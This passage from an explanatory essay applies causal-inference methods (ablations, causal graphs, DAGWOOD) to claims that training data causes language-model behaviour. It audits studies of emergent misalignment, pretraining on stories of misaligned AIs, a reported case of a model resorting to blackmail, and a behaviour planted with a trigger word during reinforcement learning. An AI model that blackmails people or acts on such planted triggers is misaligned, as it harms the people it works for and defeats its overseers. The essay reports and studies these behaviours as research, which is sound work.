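The developer also chooses the training settings, such as the starting weights and the learning rate, and the test, meaning the prompts and the scorer:

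developer's choices → training settings → weights

developer's choices → test → behaviour measure

The developer's choices are therefore a confounder. A company that worries about blackmail may filter hostile stories out of its corpus, do more safety training and write harder tests. Anyone who compares its models with another company's will see the combined result of all three.

An ablation avoids this problem because the researchers set the dataset themselves. *Credible Causal Inference Beyond Toy Models* (Geraldo Bastías, 2024) describes the operation as replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a constant. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into that variable and leaves the arrows out of it in place. No path then connects the dataset to the behaviour measure through the developer's choices, so a difference between the original and retrained models that is larger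 than noise would produce is an effect of the dataset. Correlations and attribution scores cannot provide equally strong evidence of an effect.

The ablation result is also narrower than most attribution claims require. It shows that the removed set of documents mattered, but not which of their properties affected the behaviour, by what path or under what conditions. The documents may have changed the final behaviour directly, or they may have changed the answers the model gave during reinforcement learning, from which it then learned. The same removal might have no effect on a larger model, or on one with different safety training.

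Researchers who study how texts affect human readers have analysed the question of which property acted. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, draw a graph in which a label generates a document's words. The words determine both the property of interest, T, and the document's other attributes, Z, and both of these affect the reader's response, Y. They define the effect of the property as

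τ = E[Y(T = 1, Z) − Y(T = 0, Z)]

where the average runs over Z. In words: change the property and hold everything else about the text fixed. They distinguish this from the effect of assigning the label, which may change Z as well. Removing every document that a classifier has flagged measures something like the effect of the label, whereas "this content caused this behaviour" is a claim about the property. The comparison with readers is imperfect in one respect. A study of readers can show different texts to thousands of people, but a training run has one reader, which sees everything, so each new comparison requires another run.

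### Four premises

Getting from the result of an ablation to the claim "this data caused this behaviour" takes four premises:

1. The change to the data altered only the property that the claim names.
2. Training examples act independently of one another.
3. The effect holds across training settings, random seeds and model scale.
4. The evaluation measures the behaviour that the claim names, and nobody selected models, prompts or replies according to the outcome.

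Epidemiologists make similar assumptions. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* requires that a treatment have no hidden versions, which corresponds to the premise that only the named property changed. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses breastfeeding to show why this is difficult. Some mothers who start will stop within three months, some will supplement with other milk, and some will use a bottle, so "started breastfeeding" covers several treatments that may affect a baby's weight differently. A flag for hostile AI is at least as loose, since it might cover a short story, a forum argument about a film and a research paper on AI risk.

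Editing the text gives more control than removing it, but not complete control. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a language model to alter one feature of a text and warns that such steering is "rarely 'surgical'". The steering will probably also change correlated features, even if the altered texts are assigned to readers at random.

The premise that training examples act independently loosely resembles the assumption of no interference, under which one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome. But each patient has their own outcome, while millions of training examples share one model, so what matters in training is how their effects combine. If two sets of documents act independently, the effect of removing both equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. As with effect modifiers, an ordinary causal graph cannot show whether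 the effects add up this way.

An effect that is real in one setting may not hold in another. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* lists one set of assumptions for valid estimates in the population studied and a further set for applying them to another population. A well-run ablation on a small model can satisfy all of the first set, and its result may still not hold for a large model.

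Selecting on the outcome can produce an apparent effect when there is none. Suppose a model misbehaves at random half the time, and researchers keep only the prompts on which it misbehaved. Any retrained model with the same 50% rate will seem to have improved on those prompts, no matter which training data the researchers removed.

A narrow claim needs few of these premises. Showing that the removal of certain documents from one training run lowered one score takes little more than a fair comparison and enough repetition to rule out noise. The other premises become necessary when the claim is extended from the documents to their content, from that run to training in general, or from the score to the behaviour. If one of them fails, the broader claim may still be true, but the ablation no longer supports it.

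### Finding rival graphs with DAGWOOD

People who have drawn a causal graph are not usually the best at imagining what is wrong with it. Haber, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*, turned the search for alternatives into a mechanical procedure. It starts from the graph behind an actual analysis, which contains only the cause, the outcome and the variables that the analyst adjusted for. It then generates "branch" graphs, each of which must meet three conditions:

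- It differs from the root graph.
- It is a valid causal graph, so it has no loops.
- It changes either the adjustment set or the number of paths that run along the arrows from cause to outcome.

The last condition keeps the list relevant, because it discards changes that would not affect the estimate or its meaning.

For every pair of nodes, the procedure tries adding a direct arrow each way and an unmeasured common cause of both. Haber and colleagues call the graphs that qualify "exclusion branches", because the root graph excludes the added connections. Their "misdirection branches" reverse existing arrows. If reversing one arrow creates a loop or makes no relevant difference, the procedure also reverses neighbouring arrows until it finds a graph that qualifies. An analyst who is sure of an arrow's direction, perhaps because one event came before the other, can fix it in advance. The analyst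 must then justify treating every branch on the list as negligible or impossible.

In their early preprint in 2020, Haber and colleagues described the branches as "all single-change assumptions" to the root graph. Their last revision before the article appeared in *Annals of Epidemiology* uses "minimal-change" instead, and R Documentation's *DAGs with Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*, the manual page for their software, also refers to reversing a minimal number of arrows. The later wording is more accurate, since turning a confounder into a collider means reversing two arrows. The revision also dropped the early abstract's requirement that the effect be identifiable in every branch. Read strictly, that requirement would have excluded unmeasured confounders, which are the most common threat.

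Suppose a study compares many finished models to test whether hostile AI stories in the training corpus raise the blackmail rate. The analyst adjusts for training length, because longer runs take in more stories and may also change behaviour in other ways. Given one cause, one outcome, one measured confounder and one known omission, DAGWOOD generates five branches.

| Change to the root graph | Possible meaning | After an ablation |
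|---|---|---|
| Add a known common cause of stories and blackmail | Cautious developers filter out the stories and also do more safety training | No longer possible |
| Add an unknown common cause | Something else about the developers affects both | No longer possible |
| Reverse stories → blackmail | Blackmail by an earlier model led developers to filter out the stories | No longer possible |
| Reverse length → stories | Developers with more text trained for longer, so length is a mediator | Possible if removing documents shortens the run |
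| Reverse both arrows from length | Developers with more text trained for longer, and also extended runs that did well in early tests, so length is a collider | Possible if the team uses early tests to decide when to stop |

Setting the data eliminates three of the five rivals, and a fixed number of training steps eliminates the others. But the cause in this graph is the presence of the stories as a whole. If the claim is about their content, content becomes the cause, and the common-cause branch returns in a new form:

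content ← removal → format → weights → behaviour measure

Removing documents changes the dataset's content and format together, and format may affect behaviour by itself. The intervention therefore introduces confounding between the content and the behaviour, even though it removes confounding between the dataset and the behaviour. This branch satisfies all three conditions because it adds format to the adjustment set.

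Haber and colleagues say that DAGWOOD cannot identify the correct graph or test the assumptions it lists. It also does not address whether a result applies elsewhere, and it would need extra algorithms to cover measurement error and selection bias. It is therefore most useful for the premise that only the named property changed, and of little use for the other three. They also anticipate the complaint that the lists are overwhelming, and reply that the assumptions were already in the original graph. That is fair, but a list that includes every possible unknown common cause does not help researchers decide which ones are worth an expensive training run.

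Each branch also changes the root graph in only one minimal way, whereas a real graph may be wrong in several places. In *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that experts tend to argue about particular arrows and seldom agree on a complete graph. They therefore ask which arrows are certain and which are impossible, and treat every loop-free combination of the rest as plausible. In their example with four variables, one pair may or may not have an arrow in a known direction, and another pair may have an arrow either way or none. One of the six combinations contains a loop, and the other five graphs can each imply a different effect from the same data. Checking all five is easy, but the number of graphs grows very quickly as more arrows are disputed.

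### An invented example: content or format

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team flags 10,000 documents for their content, retrains a model without them, and finds that an unwanted behaviour falls by 12 percentage points. Of the flagged documents, 8,000 are dialogues. The team believes the content was responsible, but a graph in which only the format matters explains the result equally well:

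removal → content → behaviour

removal → format → behaviour

To separate them, the team puts the flagged documents back and removes 10,000 other dialogues without the flagged content. If only content matters, this should have no effect. If only format matters, the 8,000 dialogues in the original set account for all 12 points, or 1.5 points per thousand, so removing 10,000 should produce a 15-point change.

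| Graph | Flagged documents removed | Other dialogues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 12 | 0 |
| Format only | 12 | 15 |
| Measured drop | 12 | 10 |

The behaviour falls by 10 points, which fits neither graph, so both arrows probably belong. Write c for the drop from removing a thousand documents' worth of flagged content, and f for the drop from removing a thousand documents' worth of dialogue format. If the effects are linear and simply add up, then

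10f = 10

10c + 8f = 12

These give f = 1 and c = 0.4. Content accounts for 4 of the original 12 points and format for 8. The team's original ablation was sound and its 12-point estimate was right, but the natural interpretation, that the content caused the behaviour, was mostly wrong.

This division depends on further assumptions that neither run has tested, such as that content has the same effect in a dialogue as in ordinary prose. If content acts only within dialogues, the 2,000 flagged documents in prose contributed nothing. The team could test this by removing only those 2,000, but the expected drop is just 0.8 points under the additive model and zero under the alternative, so noise would probably hide the difference.

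Noise is also a problem for the main result. If each measured drop has an independent standard error of 2 points, the estimated effect of content, 12 − 0.8 × 10 = 4, has a standard error of about 2.6. The data would then be compatible with content having no effect, and the team would need to repeat both ablations with several seeds.

Removing any 10,000 documents might also change the behaviour slightly, for instance by shortening the run. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) controls for this by applying the same intervention to matched random examples. If a random removal lowered the behaviour by 2 points, the same equations would assign 3.6 points to content, 6.4 to format and 2 to the removal itself.

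If dialogues were as common in the whole corpus as in the flagged set, a random removal would take out about as many dialogues as the flagged removal, and the difference between the two would no longer depend on format. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) states that, in general, researchers who can randomize only whole texts can estimate the effect of one feature if the other features that affect the response are unrelated to that feature.

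The unflagged dialogues may also be shorter than the flagged ones, come from different websites or contain fewer arguments. One precaution is to match each flagged dialogue with an unflagged one that a language model represents similarly, but Neubrander and colleagues show why this can fail. A representation detailed enough to capture all the relevant differences will usually capture the flagged content too, so almost no dialogues will have a similar one in the other group. They prove that if the best possible classifier mislabels a fraction R of documents, at most a fraction R/α can have a probability between α and 1 − α of belonging to the flagged group. With an error rate of 1% and α at 0.1, at most a tenth of the documents fall in this range and so have reasonable counterparts in the other group. They propose deleting or masking the words that define the property before building the representation.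 This works well when the property is defined by a list of words such as "loved" and "hated", but would be harder for a theme such as hostility in machines.

Finally, the scorer may be sensitive to format. If it tends to rate conversational replies as worse behaviour, removing dialogues could lower the score by making the replies less conversational, even if the model misbehaved as often as before. Some or all of the 8 points that the equations assign to format would then come from the scorer's bias rather than from a change in behaviour. Repeating the ablations with more seeds but the same scorer would not reveal this.

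## What medical reviews of published causal graphs found

In the invented example, the team only learned that format mattered because someone had written down a rival graph and worked out what it predicted. Health researchers have been publishing causal graphs for more than 25 years. Several reviews have checked whether readers can see these graphs, whether the researchers justified them, and whether the analysis followed them. The reviews' findings suggest what to check in an attribution paper.

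### Graphs that readers cannot check

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, examined 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using a causal graph. Only 21% stated an estimand, 62% made a graph available to readers, and 49% gave the adjustment set that the graph implied. (The abstract gives 48% for the last figure, but the count is 115 of 234.) The articles without a graph generally said little more than that the researchers had used one to choose confounders, so readers could not check the reasoning.

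The typical published graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, so drawing only 29 arrows means assuming that the variables in the other 37 pairs have no direct effect on each other. Only 37% of the graphs included an unobserved variable. An unmeasured confounder biases the estimate whether or not it appears on the graph, but leaving it off hides the problem from readers. None of the reviewed articles reported testing its graph against its data. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* does report such a test, and its authors then added arrows where the data contradicted their graph.

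Tennant and colleagues found many of the articles through citations of DAGitty, a program for drawing causal graphs, and warn that the sample does not represent all health research that uses graphs. They also didn't judge whether the graphs were plausible. Their percentages therefore describe how openly researchers reported their assumptions, and an article could do well on every measure even if its graph was wrong.

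Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from 66 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. The study researchers reported drawing 36% of the graphs at the design stage. They didn't say when they drew the others, and a graph drawn after the analysis can be used to rationalize adjustments already made. For 70% of the graphs, the researchers didn't mention any evidence for the arrows. For another 15%, they cited published evidence, and for the rest they claimed to have evidence but didn't cite it.

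In 54% of cases the researchers did not make the adjustment that their own graph implied. For 19 of the 67 graphs that identified confounders, they left at least one confounder out of the analysis, usually because the data were missing. In 23 cases they adjusted for extra variables, most of which were on the graph but were not confounders. The others were not on the graph.

Not all of these mismatches are errors. For example, adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome is normally harmless and can make the estimate more precise. Deng and Du say they did not evaluate how the mismatches related to the studies' effect estimates, so the 54% does not measure the share of results that were wrong.

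Most observational studies have no causal graph, so they can't be checked for consistency with one. In *Reporting of Confounder Selection in Observational Studies*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues sampled 623 studies from ten leading medical and epidemiological journals in 2003, 2013 and 2023. They found that 45.1% of the studies gave no justification for their choice of confounders and 6.7% used a causal model. Between 2003 and 2023, the share using a causal model rose from zero to 22.6%, and the share giving no justification fell from 48.7% to 41.5%. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* reviewed 130 observational studies that addressed causal questions and found a graph in 31% and an explicit causal aim in only 25%.

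Journals are partly responsible for the missing aims, because some do not allow causal language in observational studies. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 articles about risk factors in leading medical journals and their associated titles. Just three showed a causal structure, but some of the others gave advice that made sense only if the risk factors were causes. One study of patients with multiple sclerosis found no significant association between their treatment and severe COVID-19, and concluded that this supported continuing the treatment. Attribution researchers face no such restriction and often state their causal claims openly, which makes the claims easier to examine.

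### Which arrows need evidence

Deng and Du treat the lack of evidence for arrows as a weakness. Tennant and colleagues found that only 6% of articles with a graph cited anything to support an arrow, but they consider such citations "arguably unnecessary". Like Didelez, they regard omitting an arrow as a stronger assumption than drawing one, because omitting it rules out an effect of any size. They recommend assuming an arrow between any two variables and justifying each omission.

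If a researcher forgets either of the two arrows that make a variable a confounder, the variable drops out of the adjustment set and the estimate may be biased. An unnecessary arrow usually does much less harm, often just adding one more variable to adjust for.

Tennant and colleagues are right that omitted arrows need evidence, but evidence for the included arrows is still useful. Researchers have to decide which way each arrow points, and reversing one can turn a confounder into a mediator. Also, no data could contradict a graph that includes every possible arrow. In an attribution paper, one of the arrows is the claim being made, so researchers who say that stories about hostile AIs caused a model to blackmail need evidence for that arrow as well as for the omissions.

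Published guidance more often starts with the arrows to include. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, found 11 sources that explain how to build a graph. Six advise adding arrows one at a time where theory suggests an effect. Two advise starting with every possible arrow and removing those that researchers can argue against. Poppe and colleagues accept both methods, but say researchers should prioritise justifying the arrows they leave out. Tennant also co-wrote that review, so it is not independent support for his position.

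The guidance has gaps where attribution researchers most need help. Everyone agrees that a graph depends on expert knowledge, but none of the 11 sources describes how to consult experts, and only one explains how to search the literature. Three show how to represent the selection of participants, and one shows how to represent measurement error. In attribution, the corresponding problems are the choice of prompts and the reliability of the scorer. Poppe and colleagues include both selection and measurement in their six steps: drawing the graph early, defining the cause and outcome precisely, adding common causes, considering selection, considering measurement error, and then using the graph in the analysis.

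### Do graphs improve estimates?

None of these reviews shows that researchers who draw graphs get more accurate answers. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit is contested and argue for graphs on the grounds of transparency instead.

Testing the question directly requires a case where the true effect is known. *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues, 2024) used the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, an old heart-disease trial. Taking a placebo more faithfully should not in itself prevent deaths, so any apparent benefit is presumably bias. The researchers drew graphs in several ways and adjusted for the variables each graph implied. When they used only information from the start of the trial, all the graphs led to similar, biased estimates. When they also adjusted for variables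 that changed during the trial, the estimates differed, and the best came from a graph built by first listing predictors of death.

This is one case study, and it compares graphs with one another, not with using no graph. It suggests that a carefully drawn graph cannot make up for a lack of the right measurements. It also suggests that attribution can usefully start with a list of everything that might affect the behaviour measure, including the prompts and the scorer, rather than with the suspect data.

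### Seven questions for an attribution paper

The findings translate into questions that a reader can put to any paper claiming that certain training data caused a behaviour:

1. Which two models, real or hypothetical, does the claim compare?
2. How are the data supposed to have affected the behaviour?
3. Which other explanations does the paper rule out, and on what evidence?
4. Which relevant causes did the researchers not measure or vary?
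5. Did they choose the comparison and the behaviour measure before seeing the results?
6. Does the experiment hold fixed what the claim requires?
7. What did other reasonable methods find?

The last question matters because attribution methods often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick a method that supports the claim they want, even if other methods give negative results. A researcher could do the same without meaning to mislead, by trying several methods and reporting the one that seemed to work.

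Two recent papers illustrate how the questions apply. They are not a survey, so they cannot show how common any omission is. Both can be audited because they give far more detail than most company announcements.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a separate set of questions were then misaligned. They scored each example's influence and retrained with some examples removed. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made little difference.

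In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on four versions of a corpus. One was unfiltered, and another lacked most discussion of AI. The remaining two added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved either badly or well. Each test question described a scenario and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The team wrote synthetic documents for the scenarios in questions drawn from articles, but held back the questions drawn from textbooks.

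| Corpus | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The main texts of the two papers answer the seven questions as follows.

| Question | Paulo and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
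|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Formula for reweighting one example; experiments that remove or keep whole groups | Models trained on four specified corpora |
| Supposed path | Possibly a harmful persona that training strengthens | Models learn how AIs are expected to behave, then act accordingly |
| Explanations tested | Shorter training, example length, rated harmfulness | Familiarity with the test scenarios, order of the answers |
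| Not measured or varied | How examples interact | Differences between repeated runs |
| Choices made in advance | Not stated | Not stated |
| Held fixed | Number of training steps, in a repeat of the main test | Later training stages, but not the order of the data |
| Other methods | Two influence scores, a harmfulness classifier, ratings by a language model | Eight prompt formats, three points at which to add documents |

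Neither paper draws a causal graph, but both test some rival explanations that a graph would have suggested. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, and the results hardly changed. They also ran each filter with 12 combinations of starting values and data order. Their claim that the examples contribute unequally is therefore well supported. There is weaker support for their claim that the scores estimate how much each example contributes, because they retrained only on groups of examples. When they trained models on separate tenths of the data, the tenths with higher scores generally produced more misalignment, but this is evidence only about how the groups rank.

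Their results also point to a mediator. Training on only the least influential fifth reduced bad answers within the original domain from about 95% to just under 80%. The high-scoring examples may therefore work partly by teaching the bad-advice task more effectively, with general misalignment as a consequence:

examples → learning to give bad advice → general misalignment

examples → general misalignment

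Paulo and colleagues notice this association but don't separate the two paths, which would require comparing models that had learned the narrow task equally well. If the whole effect runs through the narrow task, filtering by influence mostly makes the training less effective. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why particular examples matter. They rated the examples on five properties, including wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting examples by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did.

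The audit of Tice and colleagues' paper is more awkward, because its subtitle is "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment". The evidence for the alignment half of that claim is strong. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions, so the model had not merely memorized what to do in familiar scenarios. The comparison with documents about badly behaved AIs is even more informative, because the two sets covered similar scenarios in similar numbers and differed mainly in what the AI chose to do.

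The evidence that portrayals of misaligned AIs cause misalignment is much weaker. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the misalignment rate by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After later training, the model trained on these documents was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, although similar documents added near the end of pretraining did have a lasting bad effect. Filtering the corpus made a larger difference, a 14-point drop, but the filter removed discussion of AI in general, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeated text from the rest of the corpus. The drop therefore cannot show that portrayals of misbehaviour were responsible. This also makes the paper weaker evidence for Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail.

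Tice and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Their error bars show variation between eight versions of the prompt, not between training runs. Variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a drop of 36 points, but it might explain a rise of 6 points. The paper discloses that runs were not repeated, so a careful reader can allow for this. Fewer readers will notice how much the word "causes" in the subtitle depends on the documents about good behaviour.

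### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Epidemiologists mostly draw graphs to find confounders. None of the 234 articles in Tennant and colleagues' review used a graph to help analyse a randomized trial, and only one of Deng and Du's 72 graphs came from such a trial. An ablation already removes confounding between the dataset and the behaviour, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking an adjustment set.

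A developer who kept the training corpus can also go back and measure variables that were missed, such as the length, source or format of every document, whereas an epidemiologist who failed to record what patients ate ten years ago can seldom find out. Developers also know the exact order of their training stages, which settles the direction of many arrows in the causal graph.

Model trainers can create a case in which they know the true cause, whereas Debertin and colleagues had to find one. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a behaviour during reinforcement learning, a nonsense reply to a made-up trigger word. It verified the cause in a closely matched setup, then tested whether attribution scores could identify the training answers responsible. At checkpoints where learning had levelled off, an answer's fluency predicted whether it contained the planted behaviour, so a score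 could appear to identify the cause when it was mostly detecting fluent text.

Another experiment that would be unethical in medicine is to give the suspected cause to a new subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on prompt-reply pairs made from web documents that an attribution method had linked to misalignment. These models did not become coherently misaligned, but models fine-tuned on synthetic pairs derived from the same documents did. This suggests that the method had found relevant material, but that the documents converted directly into pairs were not enough to cause the behaviour.

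Only people who can train the model have these advantages. Outsiders who study Claude or ChatGPT still have to rely on observational evidence for attribution, so they need a defensible adjustment set as much as epidemiologists do.

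## Removing documents versus changing a property of the data

When Tice and colleagues filtered discussion of AI out of their corpus, they filled the gap with repeated text from the remaining documents. Every ablation requires a choice between leaving the gap empty, which shortens the training run, and filling it, which trains the model on the filler. An ablation is therefore a **compound change** that alters several other properties along with the one being tested. The premise that only the tested property changed is never strictly true of a real corpus, but it can be close enough if the other changes are small or a further run shows that they have no effect.

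### What fills the gap

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) defines the treatment as the proportions of books, code, forums and other sources in a corpus, and the outcome as the finished model's performance. The proportions have to add up to 100%, so changing one changes at least one other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus is 10% stories about hostile AIs, 30% other fiction and 60% non-fiction. Each percentage point of hostile-AI stories adds 0.5 points to the rate of some bad behaviour, each percentage point of other fiction adds 0.2, and non-fiction adds nothing. A team removes the hostile-AI stories and keeps the corpus the same size.

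| Filler | Other fiction afterwards | Non-fiction afterwards | Fall in bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction | 30% | 70% | 5.0 points |
| Other fiction | 40% | 60% | 3.0 points |
| Both, in their existing proportions | 33.3% | 66.7% | 4.3 points |

All three runs remove the same documents, and all three results are correct, but each run measures the effect of exchanging those documents for something different. If a paper reports only "we removed the hostile stories", readers can't tell what replaced them.

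Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty, because people who eat less of one food usually eat more of another. *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research* distinguishes the effect of adding a nutrient to an otherwise unchanged diet from its effect relative to other sources of energy. A training run with a fixed number of tokens can only measure a relative effect. *Food substitutions revisited* notes that a study which holds total energy fixed without naming a substitute makes a substitution "inadvertently", comparing the food with a weighted average of everything else. The bottom row of the table gives the equivalent comparison for a corpus.

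Like "started breastfeeding", "training without the hostile stories" can therefore refer to different versions of an intervention unless researchers specify what the model read instead. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that estimates of an effect become unstable when researchers don't separate such versions.

### Deleting documents

An early ablation of pretraining data shows how much a deletion can change. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model answers a factual question better when more of its training documents are relevant to it. Their paper, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, takes its title from the large share of knowledge that appears only rarely on the web. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about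 the poet's birthplace. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

The team used human answers to check whether questions about rare facts are just harder, and found the opposite trend. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they had the background text in front of them, so the check mostly measures how hard the questions are to understand, rather than how hard the facts are to remember.

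Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages, and retrained it without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those with few. They concluded that the link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy is probably causal.

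However, the deletion removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and it was slightly worse overall. The team tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a shorter run would lower accuracy on those questions too. They could have removed most of the effect of shorter training by measuring the fall in accuracy on questions whose documents remained and subtracting it from the fall on the targeted questions. The pattern across questions doesn't separate the effect of deletion from that of shorter training either, because the original model did poorly on questions with few relevant documents and so had little accuracy to lose on them.

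A slightly worse model is unlikely to account for the whole drop, and the causal conclusion is probably right. The size of the effect is less certain. When the team read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% had nothing to do with the fact. Deleting the irrelevant documents still removed whatever else the model would have learned from them.

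### Replacing documents

Nadkarni and colleagues swapped documents instead of removing them, so the training run was not shortened. They studied facts that the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 first learned during a particular stretch of early pretraining. They replaced the documents matching those facts in that stretch with unrelated ones from the next stretch. This kept the number of steps and the order of the other documents the same, and more than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the originals.

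As described earlier, replacing the documents that mention both terms of a fact only partly suppressed learning, while replacing every document that mentions either term suppressed it completely. But the broad replacement changed 28.2% to 53.4% of the tokens in the stretch, compared with 1.0% to 8.5% for the narrow one. These percentages are higher than the shares of documents replaced because documents that mention the terms tend to be long.

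With up to half the text gone, one might expect the model to get worse at everything. It did not. Nadkarni and colleagues also tracked control items, meaning all the facts they had not targeted, and accuracy on those hardly moved. This is the check that the deletion from C4 lacked, and it makes a general deterioration an unlikely explanation. (The targeted facts were ones the original run had just learned, which makes them likelier to slip in any rerun, so the team compared the altered runs with reruns on the original data.)

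Control items can't rule out side effects confined to the targeted facts. If no document in the stretch mentions Paris, the model loses both the statements that Paris is the capital of France and the text from which it could learn that Paris is a city, or that the word is a plausible answer to a question about capitals. The full suppression of learning therefore shows that learning the fact required documents that mention the terms, but not that a document mentioning only one of them teaches the fact. Kandpal and colleagues found that, among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents mentioning just the subject or just the answer no longer correlated with accuracy. The two findings are compatible if documents that mention one term supply something the model needs to learn from documents that mention both.

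The paper's best evidence about the named property comes from a supplementary experiment. Instead of random filler, the team used documents that expressed the same kind of relation about other things, such as a different country and its capital. If the learning had come from general exposure to geography, this filler should have preserved some of the accuracy. Its effect was similar to that of random documents, which suggests that the learning depended on the particular pair.

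They also ran the exchange in reverse, moving matching documents from the next stretch into the current one, and the model got more of the targeted facts right early. This result is less independent of the first than it looks, because one swap replaces relevant text with unrelated text and the other does the opposite, so any explanation of the fall also predicts the rise.

Exam questions can rarely be reduced to two searchable terms, so for three multiple-choice tests the team found relevant documents with two standard retrieval methods: BM25, which matches keywords, and DPR, which compares vector representations of the question and document. They replaced 1,000 top-ranked documents per question with some of the lowest-ranked documents from the next stretch.

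| Test and model size | Accuracy, original data | After BM25 replacement | After DPR replacement | Tokens changed, BM25 / DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 17.9% / 10.9% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 16.0% / 9.7% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 5.1% / 3.2% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 8.4% / 5.1% |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 18.9% / 10.3% |
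| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

Accuracy stayed well above the 25% to 28% that always guessing the most common answer would score in every case, so neither method found all the text responsible. BM25 had the larger effect every time. Nadkarni and colleagues connect this with relevance, since GPT-5 judged more of BM25's documents relevant. But BM25 also picked longer documents, and its replacements changed 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens as DPR's. The amount of text replaced may explain some of BM25's advantage, but probably not all of it, because its effect on MMLU with the smaller model was more than three times DPR's. A run that replaced equal numbers of tokens would show how much of the advantage remains.

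Even a careful swap affects documents that only roughly match the claim. GPT-5 judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the matching method. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 agreed only moderately with a human annotator, but given them, the results are hard to interpret as the effect of removing statements of a fact.

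### Editing the text

Editing documents changes far fewer words than removing them. Nadkarni and colleagues tested editing on gender bias. They gave the model sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, asked which profession the pronoun refers to, and measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it. In documents that mentioned professions on which the model was biased, they switched the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender and trained again. Bias fell in both models, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions.

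The edits changed only 0.4% to 0.7% of tokens, but they shifted overall word frequencies at least as much as some replacements of whole documents did, presumably because pronouns are very common and every edit went in the same direction. The paper measures this shift by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1. The divergence was between 0.006 and 0.021 for the pronoun edits and between 0.003 and 0.017 for replacing the documents that mention both terms of a fact.

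Two graphs are therefore open:

edits → pronouns near the profession → bias

edits → pronouns in the whole corpus → bias

Training a model on text that uses "she" more often might make it more likely to choose "she" for any profession. Switching the same number of pronouns in documents that mention none of the professions would help to separate this general effect from one specific to the professions. The edits also ignored whom a pronoun referred to, so a document about a male engineer and his mechanic may now use the wrong pronoun for both. Such incoherence is another difference between the original and edited text.

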